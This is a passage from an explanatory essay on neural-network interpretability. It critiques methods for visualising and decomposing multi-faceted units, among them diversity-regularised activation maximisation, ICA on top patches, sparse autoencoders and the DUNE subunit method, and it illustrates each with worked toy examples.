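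Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also warned that a diversity term can create artificial differences between images. Suppose we make two images for a unit whose activation is 10 for any bird, whatever the background, and let w be the weight on the diversity term. Two identical birds score 20 − 2w, because the formula counts each pair twice. If one bird is on a branch and the other at a feeder, and the similarity falls to 0.5, the score is 20 − w. The search will therefore add a branch and a feeder, although neither affects the unit. A large enough weight can even make the search choose an image that activates the unit less. At w = 5, the two birds with backgrounds score 15, but a bird and a completely different object that activates the unit at only 6 would score 16.

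The unwanted additions in *Feature Visualization* were things like stray eyes. The images could also differ in unnatural ways. For example, those for the ball unit did not neatly separate soccer balls from golf and tennis balls. *Feature Visualization* suggests that grouping photographs would separate such kinds more naturally, but might be less helpful for understanding how the network would behave on different data.

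### How much variety a unit tolerates

In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), Cadena, Weis and colleagues also checked how much a unit's activation drops when its images are made to differ. They started from simple and complex cells in the visual cortex. Simple cells respond to stripes of a certain angle, width and position, while complex cells respond to the same stripes at any position.

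One simulation used a slightly irregular complex cell, whose response stayed above 80% of its maximum for every position of the stripes but was highest at one of them. Four of six searches with ordinary activation maximisation ended at that position. The method would therefore give the same kind of picture for this cell as for a simple cell, although the two differ mainly in how they respond to the other positions.

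To recover the other positions, Cadena and colleagues optimised a batch of images together and rewarded the distance between the two most similar images. Rewarding the average distance would have worked less well, because the images could then cluster at two opposite positions and leave the rest uncovered. With the right weight on the reward for the smallest distance, the images for the simulated cell spread evenly over all positions.

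For real networks, they raised the weight as far as they could while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum. They did this for all 256 units in an early layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, where previous methods had shown little variety. The distance between the two most similar images at least doubled for every unit, and for some it increased a hundredfold. A network with the same design but random weights allowed much less variety. The variety in the trained network therefore comes from training, and not just from the method's push for different images.

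The 90% rule solves only half of the problem in the bird example. It would reject the image that activates the unit at 6, since the pair's average would be only 80% of the maximum. But it would accept the branch and the feeder, which don't lower the activation. Cadena and colleagues were looking for such changes because they wanted to know what a unit ignores. A reader who takes each image as a separate source of stimulation would misread the results.

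It is also unclear how many images such a unit needs. One unit in VGG-19 responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the grid's position or angle. The images that excite it vary continuously, so any ten would be an arbitrary selection, and the phrase "dark grid at any position and angle" summarises them better than any one picture would.

### Choosing the theme in advance

CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, has neurons whose facets look even less alike. Its "Spider-Man" neuron responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and drawings of the comic-book hero. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method for visualising such neurons in which the researcher chooses a theme for each image, such as text or faces.

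The researcher first collects images that fit the theme and trains a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations in an earlier layer that separates these images from ordinary ones. The search then maximises

$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\bigl(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\bigr)$$

where g(x) is the list of activations in the earlier layer, f turns them into the activation of the chosen neuron, and w is the list of the probe's weights. The symbol ∇f stands for how much the neuron's activation would rise if each earlier activation rose slightly, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

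The last part is meant to stop the search from adding the theme to every image regardless of the neuron. Suppose two earlier channels are both typical of faces. Both have an activation of 2 and a probe weight of 1, but the first raises the neuron's activation by 3 per unit and the second doesn't affect it. The formula gives them 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 0 = 0, so it rewards only the facial features that also excite the neuron. A simpler bonus, w<sup>T</sup>g(x), would give both channels 2 and so favour adding a face even when the neuron doesn't respond to faces. Goh and colleagues found that the longer formula gave far better images, and they believe this filtering is the reason.

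OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, lists the themes as text, faces, logos, architecture, indoor scenes and nature. Researchers choose these themes, so the method can miss a facet that nobody thought of. The method also has no equivalent of k, because it doesn't try to count a neuron's facets.

Goh and colleagues also inspected a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% interpretable. They judged another 18% polysemantic with interpretable facets, and couldn't make sense of the remaining 6%. With so few neurons, the true share of interpretable ones could easily be anywhere from 64% to 88%. If the sample is even roughly representative, a set of images for a CLIP neuron will usually show one idea in several forms, and only sometimes unrelated ideas.

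### Sampling instead of maximising

All of these methods still look for images that excite a unit as much as possible, subject to some condition. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an extreme image can be unrepresentative even of the things that strongly excite a unit. They propose drawing random samples from a distribution in which exciting images are more common than usual:

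$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Here p(x) is how probable an image is among natural images, s(x) is the activation it causes, and β sets how strongly the distribution favours high activations. If β is zero, the samples are ordinary images. As β grows, the distribution concentrates on the images with the highest activation, and we are back to looking for a maximum. Zhou and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions with at least a given average activation, one of this form stays closest to natural images. (They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.)

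An invented unit shows what β does. Suppose 1% of photographs are close-ups of tennis balls and activate the unit at 6, another 4% show tennis courts and activate it at 4, and the rest don't activate it. The samples would then contain:

| β | Tennis balls | Courts | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 20% | 66% |
| 1 | 56% | 30% | 13% |
| 2 | 93% | 7% | under 0.1% |

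At moderate values of β, both facets (balls and courts) appear without anyone choosing a number of groups or forcing the images to differ. At high values, the courts almost vanish, although the unit responds to them two-thirds as strongly as it does to the balls.

Zhou and colleagues describe a unit whose lower-activation samples showed green surfaces and line markings, often without a ball. The samples with the highest activations all contained a clear tennis ball, and their surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only those samples would probably not mention courts when describing the unit.

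Zhou and colleagues draw the samples with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, the procedure estimates what the finished image will look like and adjusts it slightly to raise the unit's activation. The result depends on the generator as well as the unit. When they replaced a generator trained on ImageNet with one trained only on faces, an automatic score of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They acknowledge that even a broad generator may miss unnatural patterns that excite the unit. Their method also takes about twice as long to make an image as MACO, a recent form of activation maximisation.

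The tests mainly covered units that a relative of the sparse autoencoder had found in the vision model DINOv3, and only briefly covered neurons. Four people looked at sets of four images for 100 such units, without knowing which method had made each set. They named what the images in each set had in common and scored how clearly they could see it, from 1 to 4. All four gave the new method higher average scores than MACO, but the margins varied widely. One person's averages were 2.90 for the new method and 2.77 for MACO, while another's were 3.57 and 1.02.

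These scores measure how clear the images are, not whether they help anyone predict the unit's activation on a new photograph. The question about what the images share also favours units with one facet. Two pictures of dogs and two of cars would describe a dog-and-car unit well, but a rater who followed the instructions could give them a 1. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 scored sets of samples for 100 random neurons, which averaged 2.24, and 100 of the autoencoder-style units, which averaged 2.90. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that neurons mix several concepts. They may be right, but a neuron with two clear facets and a neuron that responds to nothing recognisable would both score low on this test.

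## The hypothesis that several sources stimulate each unit

Activation maximisation and sampling both produce new images. Sadeghi instead tried to take apart the photographs that already excite a unit. She hypothesised that more than one image would help to explain a neuron in detail. To find these images, she assumed that several sources of information stimulate each neuron and looked for them in VGG16 with independent component analysis (ICA), a technique for separating mixed signals.

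Several visualisations could help explain a unit even if only one source stimulates it. For example, photographs of dogs' faces from several angles might help a reader understand a unit that responds only to dogs' faces. A method that assumes several sources, such as ICA, may return several regardless of what the unit responds to, so it matters whether ICA could have returned only one.

### How ICA separates two sounds

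The usual example is a party at which two microphones record music and a voice at the same time. As Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, explains, sounds add up, so each microphone records a weighted sum of the two, with weights that depend on how close it is to each source. Suppose that at a given moment the music has amplitude s<sub>1</sub>, the voice has amplitude s<sub>2</sub>, and the microphones record

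$$x_1 = 2s_1 + s_2, \qquad x_2 = s_1 + 2s_2$$

We can write this as x = As, where x is the list of recordings, s is the list of sources, and A is the table of weights. If we knew the weights, we could easily recover the music, because 2x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> = 3s<sub>1</sub>. But ICA has to find both A and s from x alone. Shlens compares this to working out two numbers when you know only their product.

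ICA gets around the problem by assuming that the sources are statistically independent, so that the loudness of the music at any moment tells us nothing about the loudness of the voice. It then proceeds in three steps:

1. Subtract each recording's average.
2. Combine and rescale the recordings so that they are uncorrelated and all vary by the same amount. This is called whitening.
3. Rotate the result, which means mixing the whitened signals in different proportions, until the outputs are as independent as possible.

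The third step is necessary because uncorrelated signals can still depend on each other. A number that is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

The rotation step fails if the sources follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Two whitened Gaussian signals plotted against each other form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so no rotation is better than any other. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states that independence is enough to recover the sources if at most one of them is Gaussian.

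Even when ICA works, it can't determine the order, sign or scale of the sources. It might return the voice first or second, with its waveform inverted, or at twice the volume. These ambiguities rarely matter for sound, but they do for pictures.

### Eight pictures for every unit

For each channel in VGG16's 13 convolutional layers, Sadeghi collected the 100 image patches that activated it most. She then used ICA to write every patch as a weighted sum of the same eight pictures:

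$$\text{patch}_j \approx w_{j1}c_1 + w_{j2}c_2 + \dots + w_{j8}c_8$$

The c's are the components, which Sadeghi displayed as the explanation of the unit, and the w's are how much of each component patch j contains. ICA requires the number of components to be set in advance, and after trying several numbers she settled on eight for every unit. She considered a unit single-faceted if all eight components looked alike, and multi-faceted otherwise.

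Sadeghi showed the components in grey and in colour. For the colour versions, she ran ICA separately on the red, green and blue parts of the patches and then combined the results. Since the order and sign of components are arbitrary, the first red component may be unrelated to the first green one, and she doesn't mention matching them. Some of the colour pictures may therefore combine unrelated components, which makes the grey pictures safer evidence. She also tried running ICA on all three colours together, which would avoid this problem, but left out the results because they made no sense to a viewer.

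A more basic difficulty is that objects in a photograph don't add together as sounds do. An object in front hides what is behind it, and a small patch usually shows either a dog or a car. Shlens lists mutually exclusive sources among the cases that challenge ICA, and calls applying ICA to data that violate its assumptions "a gamble with no guarantees".

We can see what might go wrong with an idealised version of the dog-and-car unit. Suppose half of its patches are the same picture of a dog's face, D, and the other half are the same picture of a car front, C. Researchers who apply ICA to images usually treat each pixel as a microphone and each patch as one moment at the party. If s is 1 for a dog and 0 for a car, every patch is

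$$C + s\,(D - C)$$

Only s varies, so subtracting the average leaves one component, D − C, which looks like a dog's face overlaid with the photographic negative of a car. This unit has two sources, but ICA would return a single picture that shows neither properly. Treating each patch as a microphone and each pixel as a moment might recover both pictures in this simple case. Sadeghi doesn't specify which arrangement she used.

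It is just as easy to make the opposite error and mistake one source for several. If a unit responds only to dogs' faces, its patches may still differ in angle, lighting, fur and background, and those differences are enough to fill eight components with different-looking pictures.

### A table of classes

Sadeghi also measured how multi-faceted each unit is without using ICA. She made a table with one row per unit and one column for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each entry is the number of the unit's top 100 images that belong to that class. She computed two numbers from each row.

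One is the Gini index, best known as a measure of inequality in wealth. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures of how concentrated a list of numbers is against six requirements, and found that only the Gini index met them all. With the N numbers sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_j}\left(\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}\right)$$

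where c<sub>(k)</sub> is the k-th smallest. If M classes have equal counts and all the others have none, this simplifies to 1 − M/N. A low value means that the images come from many classes, which Sadeghi treats as a sign of a multi-faceted unit.

The other number is flatness, a measure from audio processing that is high when the counts are spread evenly. According to Madhu (2009), in *Note on measures for spectral flatness*, the traditional definition divides the geometric mean by the arithmetic mean. That would be useless here, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero and 100 images leave at least 900 of the 1,000 classes empty. Sadeghi used Madhu's alternative, which is based on entropy. If p<sub>c</sub> is the share of the images in class c, then

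$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 N}\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c, \qquad \text{Flatness} = 2^H - 1$$

Flatness is 0 if all the images come from one class and 1 if they are spread evenly across all classes. Sadeghi divided flatness by the Gini index and called the result the unit's multi-faceted (MF) degree.

Sadeghi's paper defines N in the flatness formula as the number of neurons in the layer, although each row runs over classes. This can't be right, because the first layer has 64 neurons, so a unit in it with one image from each of 100 classes would have H = 6.64 / 6 = 1.11 and a flatness of 1.15, while Sadeghi states that flatness can't exceed 1. It is probably only a misprint, since the highest MF degree she reports for any unit, 0.63, makes sense with N = 1,000. With N = 64, any first-layer unit whose images were spread evenly over more than 18 classes would have exceeded that maximum. Some surely would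 have, because early units respond to edges and colours, which occur in photographs of almost everything.

Here are the results for two invented units, using N = 1,000:

| | 50 images from each of two classes | One image from each of 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.998 | 0.900 |
| H | 0.100 | 0.667 |
| Flatness | 0.072 | 0.587 |
| MF degree | 0.072 | 0.653 |

If the two classes are a breed of cat and a type of car, the unit in the left-hand column seems to need two descriptions. Yet its MF degree is close to 0, the score of a unit whose images all come from one class. The unit in the right-hand column has the highest score that 100 images allow, but it may be an edge detector that one picture describes well. ImageNet also gives each breed of dog its own class, so the images for a unit that responds only to dogs' faces could come from dozens of classes and give it a much higher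 score than the cat-and-car unit.

Dividing by the Gini index makes little difference. With 100 images and 1,000 classes, the index always lies between 0.9 and 0.999, so the division raises the flatness by at most 11%. In practice, the MF degree measures how many classes a unit's top images come from.

### More classes early, fewer classes late

Sadeghi found that the Gini index rose and flatness fell from the early layers to the late ones. The share of multi-faceted units shrank, the share of single-faceted units grew, and most units in the higher layers counted as single-faceted. (One sentence in her discussion describes the trend the other way round, but it contradicts the abstract and the rest of the results.)

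These labels are relative, because Sadeghi called a unit multi-faceted if its MF degree was above the mean and single-faceted if it was below. The mean was 0.53. If that was the dividing line for every layer, a unit with two images from each of 50 classes would score 0.51 and count as single-faceted. Yet Sadeghi also defines single-faceted neurons as responding highly to one class, and compares them to cells in the human brain that respond to a single concept. A below-average MF degree is much weaker evidence of such selectivity than that comparison suggests.

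The most multi-faceted units in VGG16 had an MF degree of 0.63, which is about what a random draw would give. If we drew 100 images at random from 1,000 equally common classes, a few classes would come up twice, and the MF degree would average about 0.63. A unit can score this high without responding at random. For example, an edge detector's top images could come from almost any class.

One of the units that Sadeghi displays as multi-faceted is in the first layer, where the case for a single picture is strongest. A first-layer unit in VGG16 takes only 27 numbers as input, the three colour values of each pixel in a 3-by-3 square. A picture of its 27 weights and the constant it adds are enough to calculate its activation on any patch exactly.

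Sadeghi also tested whether individual units had unusually high or low MF degrees, with a significance threshold of 0.05. Most of the highest values were not significant, while the lowest ones were, and she concluded that multi-faceted units are not very common in the shallower layers. But she compared each unit only with the others in its layer. If nearly every unit in a layer has a high MF degree, none will be unusually high. The MF degree also can't exceed 0.653, so a unit can't score far above a mean of 0.53.

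Sadeghi also compared the rows of the table with each other. Units in the same early layer tended to have similar mixtures of classes, and units in later layers were less alike. She reads the similarity as another sign that early units respond to many classes. But a few photographs with very strong contrast could also produce it by exciting many edge detectors at once, and the similarity would then be weak evidence of how many sources stimulate each unit.

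### Would random patches look any different?

The components seem to support the hypothesis better. Sadeghi reports that units with a high MF degree tended to have blurred components that differed from each other, while those with a low degree had components with clearer shapes. In examples she picked by eye, some components from the third and fourth blocks of layers showed recognisable objects. She also points out that images from different classes can contain similar patterns, and that some units with high flatness had similar components, especially in the shallower layers.

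The paper lacks a comparison with patches that no unit selected. ICA finds components in those too. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The “Independent Components” of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, applied it to natural scenes and got patterns that detect edges. *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns* describes the same kind of analysis on 10,000 small patches taken at random positions, and *Measuring Streetscape Complexity Based on the Statistics of Local Contrast* reports 255 components from 100,000 patches of natural scenes. Those 255 components are not evidence of 255 sources stimulating a unit, because the analysis involved no unit.

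Given 100 random patches, Sadeghi's procedure would presumably also return eight components, and they would probably look different from each other. By her rule, that would indicate a multi-faceted unit. The components from a unit's top patches would be evidence for several sources only if they differed from the random ones in a way we could specify beforehand.

It is also unclear how stable the components are. A hundred patches for eight components is 12 or 13 patches each, compared with almost 400 each in the study of streetscapes. Shlens warns that the quantity ICA optimises is extremely difficult to estimate from limited data, and that the search can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best. One could test the components' stability by splitting a unit's top 200 patches into two sets and running ICA on both. If the two sets gave very different components, the components would be a poor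 guide to what stimulates the unit.

### Was it the first proposal of its kind?

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues made one synthetic image for each facet of a unit. Sadeghi cites their paper and describes their method, so it is hard to accept her statement that, to her knowledge, hers was the first study to propose a set of images to show what a neuron in a deep network has learned. Erhan and colleagues had also suggested, in 2009, showing all the results of a search.

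In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues listed five kinds of such methods. One kind maximises the activation of two units at once. Pairing a "bird" unit with an "apron" unit, and then with a "candles" unit, gives two different pictures of birds that both activate the "bird" unit. Another kind adds noise to the image at every step of the search.

Sadeghi may well have been the first to use ICA on a unit's top patches, which is a narrower and more plausible claim. All five of those methods synthesise images by activation maximisation, whereas she split real patches into components. She also stated the underlying assumption about sources more explicitly than most.

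### How to test the hypothesis

To confirm that a component is a source of stimulation, someone would have to show it to the network and measure the unit's activation, which Sadeghi didn't report doing. A component has no fixed sign or scale and lacks the average that ICA subtracted, so the tester would have to try both signs, match the contrast of ordinary patches, and add the average back. Even then, a weak response would be hard to interpret, since the unit might still respond to a natural picture of the same thing.

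New photographs in which one component is strong and the other seven are weak would be more informative. They should activate the unit much more than randomly chosen photographs do if that component is a source, but not if it is only part of the background, such as the sky behind a bird.

It would make sense to try the method first on artificial units with a known number of sources. We could make a unit with two sources by adding the activations of a channel that responds only to dogs' faces to those of a channel that responds only to car fronts. If ICA can't tell this unit from the dog channel alone, its results for VGG16 are weak evidence of how many sources the real units have. We should also let the number of components vary, because a method that returns eight pictures for every unit can't be used to count the sources.

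If the method passed these tests, it might show that many units have several sources, but it is unlikely to show that every unit does. Sadeghi concludes that most units in the higher layers are single-faceted.

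## The case for dividing the unit or describing something else

Sadeghi divided up the photographs that excite a unit in order to explain the unit itself. Many researchers now doubt that the unit is the right thing to explain. A list such as "dogs' faces or car fronts" may be accurate, but we can't tell from it which of the two the network has detected when the unit is active. The network can often label photographs of dogs and cars correctly, so some of the information that distinguishes them must lie in other units. On this view, a longer list describes the ambiguity without resolving it. Some researchers therefore describe combinations of units, while others divide each unit into parts.

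### Three concepts in two units

The usual reason for describing combinations is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Two units are enough to show how a layer could represent more concepts than it has units. Suppose the layer has to represent dogs, cars and flowers, and its units can take negative values. Training might give each concept its own pair of activations:

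$$\text{dog} = (0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \text{car} = (0.5,\ -0.87), \qquad \text{flower} = (-1,\ 0)$$

Each pair is a direction, a fixed combination of the two units. The three directions are 120 degrees apart when drawn as arrows from one point.

Unit 1 responds equally to dogs and cars, so anyone who looked only at its top-activating photographs would call it polysemantic. But later layers receive the activations of both units. They can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that concept's pair, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero. For a photograph of a dog, the "dog" reading is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1. The "car" reading is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.87 × 0.87, or about −0.5, which becomes 0.

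| In the photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | "Dog" reading | "Car" reading | "Flower" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flower | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are right when one concept is present, too low when two are, and useless when all three are. A network would benefit from this arrangement only if the concepts rarely occurred together, as is true of most pairs of things in photographs. A larger layer, with hundreds of units, can also have far more nearly perpendicular directions than units, and readings along these directions barely affect each other.

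### Polysemantic units without superposition

Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition, as Lecomte and colleagues showed in a 2024 study cited by Barez and colleagues. Suppose the two units in our example had to represent only dogs, as (0.7, 0.7), and cars, as (0.7, −0.7). Unit 1 would again respond to both, although the layer has enough units to give each concept its own. The sum of the two activations is nonzero only when a dog is present, and unit 1's activation minus unit 2's is nonzero only when a car is present.

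A unit may also be one step in a calculation. A network could multiply two quantities, x and y, by using the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

A unit that computes x + y is active when either x or y is large. Its top-activating inputs might then seem to have two unrelated sources, even though "the sum of x and y" describes the unit completely.

Or the unit may represent a single concept that the researcher doesn't recognise. Barez and colleagues point out that networks may represent things people have no words for. Someone who had never heard of wind chill might well call a unit polysemantic if it responded to both low temperatures and strong winds.

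The remedy depends on the cause. For the layer with two concepts, two new directions are enough. For the layer with three, any two directions leave some concepts mixed, so a full account needs more directions than units. For the sum and wind chill, the remedy is a better description of the unit itself.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Researchers can't usually work out the directions by hand, as we could for two units. A sparse autoencoder learns them from the layer's activations, without labels. It turns the list of activations h into a longer list z, with one number for each direction, and then tries to rebuild h from z:

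$$z = \max(0,\ W_{\text{in}}h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z$$

Each column of W<sub>out</sub> is one direction. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The toy layer shows why the penalty matters. Its three directions add up to zero, so we can write the activations for a dog as one "dog", or as two "dogs" plus one "car" plus one "flower". Both sums are exact, but the numbers in z add up to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours the first.

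Barez and colleagues report that many directions found in this way are much easier to describe than individual neurons, and that changing some of them alters the model's behaviour. Researchers generally describe a direction the same way they describe a unit, by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

### Pictures of channels and pictures of directions

If directions are better to describe than units, activation maximisation should produce clearer pictures for them. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, compared the two in one layer of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5. Because a channel may do different things at different denoising steps, they made separate pictures for up to three steps at which each channel or direction was especially active, and repeated each picture with five random seeds.

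The pictures for one ordinary channel mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. Those for another showed butterfly-like shapes at one step and little but noise at the others. The directions gave clearer results. One produced coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, at every step and from every seed. Another produced human figures at two of its three steps and nearly plain pictures at the third.

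The diagonal direction is the best example. The images that activated it most had no object or texture in common, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski say that its meaning was not clear from those images alone. Someone who grouped them by content would have written several wrong descriptions. The same is true of the channel that Zeiler and Fergus found to respond to grass.

It is less clear that the channels were polysemantic. All the dataset images for the first channel showed animals, so "animals" may describe it well. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the poor pictures to extreme inputs that exploit the mixture of concepts in a channel. They note that the first channel's activation reached 14.3, when it normally peaks at 3 to 5. But the diagonal direction also exceeded its normal peak of 3 to 4, reaching 10.6, and its pictures were clear.

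They also tuned the method separately for channels and directions, using their own judgement of the pictures, and compared only two of each in detail. They had nobody else rate the results, whereas other researchers have compared units and directions in experiments with human participants.

### Different routes into the same unit

Besides replacing units with directions, researchers can separate the inputs that excite a unit by how they affect the rest of the network. Dogs and cars, for example, may excite a unit equally but affect other units differently. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), O'Mahony and colleagues group a unit's top-activating inputs by the activations of the whole layer. Dogs and cars excite different neighbouring units, so they should form separate groups, and each group gives a direction. PURE, a 2024 method by Dreyer and colleagues,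 groups the inputs by the earlier units through which they excited the unit.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) calls both methods "virtual" because they separate a unit's concepts without producing parts that can be switched off. The paper's own method, also called DUNE, uses the routes into a unit to build subunits that can be switched off.

DUNE starts from what each unit in the previous layer adds to the unit's activation. If W is the list of weights and q the list of earlier activations, multiplying them entry by entry gives the contribution vector c:

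$$c = W \odot q, \qquad f = \sum_j c_j + b$$

Here b is the unit's constant, and f is the activation before any negative total is set to zero. Suppose the invented dog-and-car unit has three inputs: a muzzle detector with a weight of 8, a grille detector with a weight of 7, and a detector of shiny round shapes, which responds to both eyes and headlights, with a weight of 2. The constant is −4, as before. A dog's face that activates the muzzle and round-shape detectors at 1 contributes (8, 0, 2), so the unit's activation is 6. A car front contributes (0, 7, 2), which gives 5.

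DUNE divides the unit in four steps:

1. Collect the inputs that activate the unit most, compute the contribution vector for each, and scale every vector to the same length. Strong and weak responses that arrive by the same route then look alike.
2. Group the vectors with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for regions where points lie close together. It works out the number of groups from the data and can leave ambiguous points out. If there is only one group, the unit stays whole.
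3. Average the vectors in each group. In our example, this gives (0.97, 0, 0.24) for dogs and (0, 0.96, 0.27) for cars.
4. Create one subunit per group and divide the original weights among them.

For the last step, DUNE compares the groups' averages for each earlier unit, ignoring their signs. With K subunits and a winning set S, subunit s receives

$$w_j^{(s)} = \begin{cases} W_j/|S| & \text{if } S \text{ wins and contains } s \\ 0 & \text{if } S \text{ wins without } s \\ W_j/K & \text{if no set wins} \end{cases}$$

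A set gets a detector's weight if its lowest average, multiplied by a margin ρ, is higher than every average outside the set. With ρ = 0.5, the dog subunit gets the muzzle detector's weight, since 0.5 × 0.97 is more than 0, and the car subunit gets the grille detector's. For the round-shape detector, 0.5 × 0.27 is less than 0.24, so the two subunits share the weight. DUNE tries 20 values of ρ for each unit and keeps the one that makes the subunits respond most selectively to their own groups. It divides the constant according to each subunit's average share of the weights, which is half in this example.

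| | Muzzle weight | Grille weight | Round-shape weight | Constant | Dog's face | Car front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 8 | 7 | 2 | −4 | 6 | 5 |
| Dog subunit | 8 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 7 | −1 |
| Car subunit | 0 | 7 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 6 |

In every column, the two subunits add up to the original unit. If the network uses their sum in place of the unit, its output doesn't change.

### Any division adds up

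A bad division could be just as exact. We could give one subunit the weights 5, 3 and 2 and the constant −4, and the other the weights 3, 4 and 0 and no constant. Their activations would be 3 and 3 for the dog, and 1 and 4 for the car. These also add up to 6 and 5, but both subunits respond to both the dog and the car. An exact division guarantees that the network works as before, but its subunits may not correspond to anything.

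Bağcı and colleagues therefore measured whether the subunits were easier to describe than the original units. Their main test used the 768 outputs of a late layer in DINOv2, a vision network that learned from unlabelled photographs. Each output had about eight subunits on average. DINOv2 processes an image as small patches, so they sampled two patches from each of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs and took the 400,000 that activated each unit most. This is about the top 15%, a much wider range than the top 9 or top 100 images used in most earlier work.

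The coherence score is the average similarity between the 100 images that most activate a unit or subunit, weighted towards the stronger activations. The simulation score is 100 times the correlation between the actual activations and those predicted from a single concept, measured on images that weren't used to choose that concept. "Information kept" is the share of the variation in the original activations that the replacement recovers.

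| | Coherence | Simulation | Classification accuracy | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Random division | 35.7 | 13.4 | 84.3% | 100% |
| PCA, all components | 23.4 | 9.1 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

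The most informative comparison is with the random division of each unit's weights, which was as exact as DUNE but no more coherent than the original units. DUNE's gain in coherence must therefore come from how it grouped the contributions, which is good evidence that different kinds of input tend to reach these units by different routes.

The coherence score probably overstates the gain, because it relies on DINOv2's representations of the images. When Bağcı and colleagues grouped patches directly by those representations, coherence rose to 80.1 but the simulation score was only 25.7. They also measured similarity with CLIP, a separate network, using each unit's top 30 images. The CLIP similarity score rose from 59.9 for the original units to 68.0 for the subunits, a smaller but more convincing improvement. They also had three vision-language models judge which of two sets of images was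 more coherent. The subunits won 67% of their comparisons and the original units 43%, though another method, Semi-NMF, won 78%.

The simulation score more than tripled, but 34.1 is a correlation of only about 0.34, so one concept usually predicts a subunit's activation poorly. The improvement also varied between networks. In the convolutional network ConvNeXtV2, coherence rose from 9.9 to 32.7, while the simulation score rose only from 18.2 to 18.5. The Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder reached 33.0 there. In a larger version of DINOv2, DUNE scored 30.2 and the Archetypal autoencoder 37.2.

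Results in language models were also mixed. In one layer of the small model Gemma 3 270M, the simulation score rose from 1.5 to 8.3, higher than for any of the sparse autoencoders. In another test, a language model had to find the one passage out of five that did not activate a subunit. It succeeded 20.8% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The success rate rose to 38.3% when the four activating passages had to reach at least 75% of the subunit's highest activation. Passages that activate a subunit strongly therefore seem to have much more in common than those that activate it weakly.

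We also can't take the number of subunits as the number of sources. HDBSCAN picks the number of groups for each unit, but the settings determine how fine the groups are. DINOv2's units averaged about four subunits when DUNE used each unit's top 60,000 patches, about eight when it used 400,000, and about eleven when it also accepted smaller groups. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted these settings so that DUNE would have about as many subunits as the sparse autoencoders had directions. Two subunits may also be two facets of one concept, since close-ups of dogs and dogs in the distance might reach a unit by different routes.

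### Removing a cake from a caption

If a subunit represents cakes, suppressing it should affect how the network handles cakes and little else. Bağcı and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-OneVision, a model that writes captions for images. They asked it questions such as "Is there a cake in the image?" and identified the subunits that pushed the answer towards "yes". They then suppressed those subunits while the model described the image, and checked whether the caption still mentioned the cake and the other objects it had mentioned before.

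They did this for 2,955 pairs of an image and an object, and varied both the number of subunits and how strongly they suppressed them. Stronger suppression removes the target more often but damages the rest of the caption, so the fairest comparison is between settings that removed it about equally often:

| What they suppressed | Captions without the target object | Other objects still mentioned |
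|---|---|---|
| Original units | 55% | 41% |
| Matching Pursuit directions | 53% | 60% |
| DUNE subunits | 54% | 67% |

This is better evidence than exactness, because a division that mixed dogs with cars should not allow such selective changes. DUNE has a large advantage over the original units and a modest one over the sparse autoencoder. But the comparison doesn't include a random division, so we can't tell how much of DUNE's advantage comes from having more parts to choose from.

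Some changes also replaced an object instead of removing it. In one caption the dog became a bird, and in another a train became a tractor. Because the test suppresses many subunits from many units together, it is weak evidence that DUNE divided any particular unit correctly.

### What directions and subunits leave unsolved

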